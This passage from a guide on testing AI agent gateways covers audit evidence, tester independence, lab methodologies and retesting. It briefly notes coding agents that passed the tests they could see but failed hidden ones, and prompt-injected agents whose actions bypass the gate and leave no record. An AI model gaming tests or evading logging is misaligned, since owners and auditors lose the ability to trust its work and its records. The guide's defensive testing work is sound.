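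Two other measurements are better evidence of completeness. The researchers had a list of the stages they expected to see in 53 scenarios, and AGATE recorded 334 of the 376 expected stage events (89%) on one platform and 328 (87%) on the other. Some events were missing because a policy had refused a step, and others because AGATE couldn't observe parts of the test set-up or the network.

In a separate audit on the agent platform OpenClaw, the researchers compared the collected records with the platform's own. On the routes covered, all 37 runs and 37 tool calls had a counterpart. But a malformed identifier also created a record of a run that never happened, and no effect event recorded one effect that occurred about 25 seconds after its tool call finished. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an action which bypasses the gate may leave neither a record nor a visible gap. A team can use replay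 to find faults in how it stores and processes evidence, but it still needs the file service's ledger to find missing actions.

### Good design and working over a period

Passing a test on one day doesn't show that a policy worked for the rest of the month. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A, 2021), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, helps separate the questions of whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. NIST warns against treating an assessment as a checklist or a simple pass or fail. Assessors can examine documents and mechanisms, interview people, or test a mechanism by running it under specified conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. A red-team exercise mainly uses testing.

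For report.txt, the evidence might divide as follows:

| Question | Evidence of good design | Evidence that it worked in November |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules forbid the deletion? | The policy file, the owner's statement of the task and the scripted tests | Every change to the rules and grants during the month |
| Do all calls reach the policy? | The inventory of routes and tests of each one | The file service's ledger, matched with the policy's log for the whole month |
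| Does a person decide on held calls? | The written procedure and a trial of it | Each answer, as recorded by the service that issues grants |
| What happens when the filter fails? | The setting and the failure tests | Every outage, with the traffic that passed during it |

Zhao's email example shows why the middle column can't replace the last one. The agent's configuration includes an approval step, but that doesn't show whether a person approved the emails it sent in March. The authorization server in the example has also lost its log for the hour in which the agent sent one email. Zhao calls the verdict on that email undecidable, since the grant may have existed, and treats the lost log as a separate finding.

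If no out-of-scope requests arrive during a month, the policy hasn't been tested, so the owner can occasionally send a forbidden request against a dummy file and keep the result with that month's records.

### Secrets and unpatched flaws

Evidence records can contain access tokens, personal data and instructions for exploiting an unpatched flaw. The safest way to handle a token is never to store it, and AGATE masks sensitive keys before saving an event. Masking doesn't suit material an auditor may need later. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore encrypts the contents of events and lets the operator disclose them one event at a time.

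Deleting old data doesn't have to break a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content, but not the encrypted content itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the entry and logs the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the decision took place.

A hash can reveal a short secret such as a four-digit PIN, because anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and look for a match. The team should add a long random value to the secret before hashing it and keep that value private. It should also avoid redacting the field that decides the outcome. An auditor who can't see which file the assistant named can't tell whether the request was out of scope, but a consistent label such as "user 2's file" may be enough.

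For an unpatched flaw, the owner should get the full record immediately. The public version can give the failed claim, the severity and the date, but omit the request. Liu reported that a confidential note can leave through an ordinary argument but withheld the test's code and raw observations. If a team also timestamps a salted hash of the withheld record, readers can check that the record released after the fix is the original. The published totals should include the failed run from the start, even while its details are secret.

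## Independent testers, published test plans and retesting

Good records let an auditor confirm that a test was run as reported, but not that it was the right test to run. A gateway vendor could keep flawless records of 500 attacks that it chose because its product stops them, so readers also need to know who made the decisions behind the result.

### What independence requires

Five decisions matter most:

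- Who pays for the test. A lab that hopes for the vendor's next contract has a reason to be gentle.
- Who chooses the cases. A vendor will tend to think of the attacks it has already dealt with.
- Who configures the product. An engineer can make a filter stricter for the test, and customers who use the normal setting won't get the same protection.
- Who sees the results first. A vendor with early access can point out a real mistake in the set-up, but it can also argue for a softer score.
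- Who controls publication. If vendors can withhold bad reports, the published ones will make the whole market look better than it is.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts an older standard for critical software, which distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, to AI agents that write both a program and its tests. The verifier must not share the builder's reasoning or tests, the builder must not be able to configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier must gain nothing from a pass. All three conditions also make sense for testing a gateway or a policy.

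They also measured part of the benefit, using 46 seeded faults in three small services. A verifier model without the builder's context detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests. The builder's programs were correct, but its tests had missed some subtle interactions. The verifier occasionally expected a wrong result. Using a verifier from a different AI provider did not improve detection. The study is about ordinary software, but it suggests that a red team gains more from working out its own tests from the requirements than from belonging to another company.

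### AMTSO's rules for product tests

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is an industry body that includes security vendors and testing labs. Its Testing Protocol Standard governs how a lab conducts a public test. Under this standard, SecureIQLab promises in its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) to announce the test publicly, treat all products equally, disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest, and charge vendors no extra fee for being tested. AMTSO collects comments and issues compliance reports on tests, such as its July report on a test of Android antivirus apps (AMTSO, 2026). Compliance covers the lab's conduct, while SecureIQLab alone is responsible for the content of its plan, including the choice of attacks.

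AMTSO has separate advice on what to test. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) went out for public review in June, and according to AMTSO's *Documents* page, the organization adopted the guidelines on September 2. The June draft contains several rules that would improve much of the published research:

- An attack normally counts only if it works in the same environment with the product switched off. Testers should check this before the test and, where feasible, again afterwards.
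- If the model refuses an attack by itself, the product gets no credit.
- Testers disclose where their cases came from, and no single vendor's cases should dominate.
- False positives appear separately from the attack results.

Other parts of the draft are better suited to comparing products than to finding which control failed. A product earns credit for stopping an attack at any stage, so an effective filter can hide a weak authorization policy. AMTSO also counts a request for user approval as prevention, although it wants reports to separate automatic blocks from those that depend on a person. Readers should check for that breakdown before adding up the "prevented" column.

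The draft's contributors include employees of testing labs, such as SecureIQLab, and of companies that sell security products, such as Gen Digital and F-Secure. Vendors therefore help write the guidelines for testing products like their own. This seems acceptable for guidelines, because vendors know how such products fail and the draft lists the contributors' names on its first page, but it would be much worse for choosing the cases in a particular test.

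### SecureIQLab's test plan

The plan covers products that inspect traffic to and from language models, such as "LLM firewalls" and network platforms with similar features. It has 32 scenarios:

| Group | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, payment card data, oversized prompts |
| Output | 13 | Leaks of sensitive data, harmful content, invented citations, unsafe plugin use |
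| Retrieval | 3 | Poisoned documents, weaknesses in the document database |
| Legitimate traffic | 8 | Security training material, a 16-digit number that isn't a card number, a very long contract |

This is mainly a test of content filtering. Only one of the 24 attack scenarios, "excessive agency", tests whether a manipulated model can trigger unsafe actions through plugins, and SecureIQLab states that it does not evaluate dedicated runtime firewalls. The plan also excludes standalone firewalls for agents and MCP. A high score would therefore give some evidence that a product can find the planted sentence in report.txt, but almost none about whether an authorization policy would deny the deletion.

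Two of the output scenarios also depend on the lab's own application, because they test whether it encodes web content and prepares database queries safely. The application normally handles these tasks, rather than a firewall in front of it.

For each threat, a product scores 100% if it blocks and logs the attack, 75% if it only blocks it, 25% if it only logs it and 0% if it does neither. Logging deserves some credit, but a combined score can hide how many attacks succeed. A product that blocks every attack and logs none averages 75%. So does a product that logs every attack but blocks only two thirds of them, because it scores 100% on those and 25% on the rest. Buyers should ask for the number of blocked attacks, and separately for the number of false positives, since the score covers only threats.

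The plan does fairly well on the five decisions. SecureIQLab funds the test itself and chooses the cases. It lists 18 products under consideration, including ones from Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, and it can buy a product if the vendor doesn't volunteer. It uses vendors' recommended default settings, without custom tuning, and isolates each product's environment. Vendors see their results before publication and have two weeks to dispute them. The lab retests only for confirmed configuration errors and applies any change in scoring to all vendors.

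Two of SecureIQLab's arrangements deserve more caution. The lab sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing, and a vendor with a poor score is unlikely to buy, so the lab has some financial interest in good results even though no vendor commissioned the test. Vendors can also ask to withdraw at any time before the dispute phase ends, even after seeing their scores. A bad score isn't a valid reason, but the lab may accept a request if it decides that publication would not serve the public interest. It then lists the product as "Tested, not published", so readers at least know that a result exists.

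### NSS Labs' methodology

NSS Labs, another testing company, covers more of what agents do. The methodology it released in April (NSS Labs, 2026) has eight dimensions, including the security of agents and their tool calls, and the accuracy of policy enforcement. Others are prompt injection, data leaks, behavior under stress, logging and performance. The company plans to use hundreds of thousands of attack variations, including misuse of tools and APIs.

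That could make it a test of authorization as well as filtering, depending on how the lab labels the tool calls. Counting how many dangerous-looking calls a product blocks tests only filtering. Deleting report.txt, for example, is harmful only if the user hasn't asked for it, so testing authorization requires the same call under two different tasks, one where it should be allowed and one where it should be blocked. A product that recognizes only dangerous-looking calls would get one of the two wrong.

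NSS Labs tests each product against the features that its vendor documents publicly, so it doesn't penalize a filter for lacking an authorization engine that the vendor never claimed it had. Two products may therefore take different tests, and their totals may not be comparable. If a report doesn't mention a capability, that doesn't mean the product passed a test of it. NSS Labs says that it does not aim to declare a single winner.

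Vendors do not see all the test cases beforehand, which makes it harder for them to prepare. The public announcement and NSS Labs' summary of the methodology describe the scope but not the scoring rules, fees or funding source. A buyer should get all three before relying on a result.

The industry's involvement also raises questions. Keysight Technologies, which has experience building test environments, is the program's lead partner. A month before the methodology came out, NSS Labs published a white paper on testing AI guardrails with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft (Knowles, 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*). F5 has a product on SecureIQLab's list, and AWS sells prompt-injection filters for its own gateway. This doesn't show that any of these companies influenced a score, but a report on their products should disclose their role in the program.

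### The results so far

AMTSO's calendar entry for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives July 20 as the publication date. Three days earlier, AMTSO had mentioned a backlog of overdue tests in its calendar. Neither SecureIQLab nor NSS Labs appears to have published results from its AI test by early December 2026. The calendar lists SecureIQLab's test as TP193, while the test plan gives TP158, so TP193 is the number to use when searching for its results.

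The closest published figures come from a different SecureIQLab test, of 12 cloud services that protect websites and APIs. *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports that nine of the 12 scored 100% against prompt injection and that the lowest score was 35%. On broken object level authorization, where a caller tries to reach someone else's data, six products scored 100% and four scored zero, with an average of 58.3%.

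This fits the suspicion that products filter content better than they check permissions, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because a service in front of an application often doesn't know who owns which record, and the application has to make that check anyway. Readers also need the component scores as well as the total. SecureIQLab left the language-model results out of its "Complete Security Score", so a product could do badly on prompt injection without lowering that score. Six products scored zero on protecting WebSocket connections, at least one of them because it doesn't support WebSocket.

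### Testing one organization's deployment

A product test can help an owner choose a gateway, but it can't show whether the gateway protects report.txt, because the default settings contain no rule about that file. The grants, exceptions, scheduled jobs and routes that bypass the gateway exist only in the owner's deployment.

Labs and local teams also label test requests differently. A lab needs attacks that are wrong for every customer, such as sending a password to a stranger. A local team can test requests that are wrong only under its own organization's rules, such as a payment 1,000 above the owner's limit. The local team should also score each layer separately so the owner knows what to repair.

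What the team can conclude depends on the access it gets:

| The testers receive | What they can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user's account and a document they can edit | What an outsider or a user could achieve | Which layer stopped the attacks that failed |
| Also the logs, the policy file and the file service's ledger | Which layer stopped each attack, and which routes avoid both | Whether the tests would notice a fault |
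| Also a staging copy that they can change | Whether seeded faults are noticed, and what happens when a filter fails | Whether production has the same settings |

More access makes a test more informative, and an attacker who has been inside the company for months could already have read the policy file. But reading the file first can lead testers to copy its mistakes into their expected answers. Sion and April have a good solution, a verifier that writes tests from the specification and the public interface, freezes them, and only then reads the program and adds more. A red team can likewise write its scripted requests from the owner's statement of the task before it opens the policy file.

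Independence is harder to arrange for a gateway red-team than for a product test, because the gateway's owner usually pays the testers, supplies the environment and sees the results first. An internal team can still do useful work if it doesn't report to the people who run the gateway. When customers or a regulator will rely on the result, the contract with an outside team should specify who receives the full report and bar the owner from quoting only the favorable parts.

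### Permission to test and disclosure of flaws

The testers need written permission before they send anything. The permission should list the systems, accounts, techniques and dates, and name someone who can stop the test at any hour. The owner can give permission only for systems it controls. An agent's tools often belong to other companies, and attacking the owner's mailbox on a hosted mail service also attacks the provider's service. The team should get the provider's consent or replace the service with a stand-in server. AMTSO wants testers to host any services that appear external themselves or isolate them from the public, and to use synthetic or approved data.

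Who hears about a flaw first depends on where it is. Only the owner can fix a bad rule the owner wrote, but if the gateway drops its policy when a message is too long, every other customer has the same problem and the vendor has to know. Owners sometimes prefer to keep quiet about product flaws, so the contract should allow testers to report them to the vendor without naming the owner, and should set a date after which the testers may publish.

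SecureIQLab and AMTSO both follow this general pattern of private disclosure and time for a repair before publication. But even when a flaw is fixed quickly, affected customers still need to be told about it. In the Amazon Quick case, AWS did not notify administrators who had relied on the broken setting, and they could not know to check their old logs.

### Public and private test cases

Publishing the test cases lets others check the labels, repeat the test and find mistakes in it, but it also lets vendors train on the cases. Sion and April cite research in which coding agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden tests of the same requirements. Similarly, a vendor that tunes a filter to published attacks can, without any dishonest intent, produce one that blocks those attacks but misses unpublished ones.

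As a compromise, SecureIQLab publishes the objective of each scenario but not the details, so vendors know that the test includes a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card, but not which number or what text it appears in. NSS Labs also limits what vendors can see in advance. Neither approach lets an outsider judge a particular case before the test, so a lab should publish some of its cases afterwards and replace them in the next round.

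The value of keeping tests secret from the vendor depends on the control. No set of tests can cover every wording a filter might receive, but the team can test a small policy on every combination of caller, action, file, grant and approval. A vendor that sees this full list can pass only by making the policy right for every combination. Secrecy still helps with what no list can cover, such as unusual file paths and sequences of permitted calls.

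When a test fails, the people who maintain the control need enough detail to repair it. Sion and April propose giving them a counterexample, which consists of the request, the observed behavior and the requirement that the behavior violated. The maintainers do not get the rest of the tests or a suggested fix. Testers stay out of the repair because they would later have to judge their own fixes.

### What governments ask for

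On May 1, 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Zuplo, which sells an API gateway, summarizes this guidance and related work in four demands: least privilege, a verified identity for each agent, a way to stop an agent immediately, and a record of who did what. Zuplo says that these demands are not yet binding on most teams, but that security reviewers will soon expect teams to meet them.

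These demands describe the controls but don't specify who should test them. They can still be turned into tests. For least privilege, the agencies tell owners to limit rights to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", and these are roughly the elements that a scripted test should vary one at a time. For identity, testers can have one agent present another's token. They can also check whether the log names the agent that acted, because the guidance describes a confused deputy that acts under a trusted identity and so produces log entries that look legitimate.

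Testers can easily overlook the stop control. Zuplo reports that when it revoked an agent's token mid-run, the gateway rejected the next call. An independent team should repeat that test on every route in its inventory, because revoking a token at the gateway may not stop a browser that is already signed in or a job that is already running. The team should also check what happens to calls that were awaiting approval when the owner used the stop control.

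### When to test again

A result applies to the versions that the team tested. Each change below is a reason to test again, using some new cases and a regression set that stays the same from one round to the next.

| Trigger | Repeat from the fixed set | Add |
|---|---|---|
| New model or system prompt | Live runs with doctored files and with ordinary tasks | Attacks developed against the new model; its out-of-scope requests, replayed against the policy |
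| Change to the policy, grants or roles | All scripted requests, including those it should allow | Requests close to the changed rule, and a seeded fault in that rule |
| New tool, or a new description or schema | The inventory of routes and the scripted requests for related tools | Ways to reach a protected action through the new tool, alone or after a permitted read |
| New gateway version, filter or threshold | Tests of identity, protocol, content and filter failure | Attacks and innocent texts that the filter's maintainers haven't seen |
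| Repair of a flaw | The case that failed and the legitimate requests most like it | Variations written by someone who hasn't seen the repair |
| Incident or newly published attack | All tests of the affected control | A safe reconstruction of the event |
| No known change | A small set of probes every week | A full test by outsiders every year |

The weekly and yearly intervals are a starting point, and an owner whose agents move money may want shorter ones. The scripted requests cost so little that they can run automatically before every policy change goes live. Live-model tests cost more, so a team might run a small sample after a minor edit to the system prompt and the full set after changing the model. The weekly probes are meant to catch unannounced changes to hosted models and filters.

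A retest after a repair needs to include variations on the original case as well as the case itself. After an NSS Labs test of company firewalls, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet issued updates within a couple of weeks and scheduled retests, according to InsideCybersecurity's *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*. The vendors responded well, but if the retests covered only the evasions from the first report, a narrow patch for each one would pass.

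The team should report the fixed and the fresh cases separately, because only the fixed ones allow a direct comparison with the previous round. The average score in SecureIQLab's test of web protection services rose from 74.51% to 86.80% between two editions, but the editions covered different sets of vendors, so the rise doesn't show that any product improved.

Fresh cases raise a similar problem within one deployment. Suppose a filter missed 20 of 200 fixed documents (10%) before an update and now misses 12 (6%), but also misses 15 of 50 fresh ones (30%). The vendor may have tuned the filter to the fixed set, or the fresh documents may be harder. The team can find out more by running the 50 fresh documents through the old version. If that version also misses about 15, the update has brought no visible gain outside the fixed set. If it misses only 5, the update has probably made the filter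 worse at catching new attacks, and the owner may want to return to the old version while the vendor investigates.
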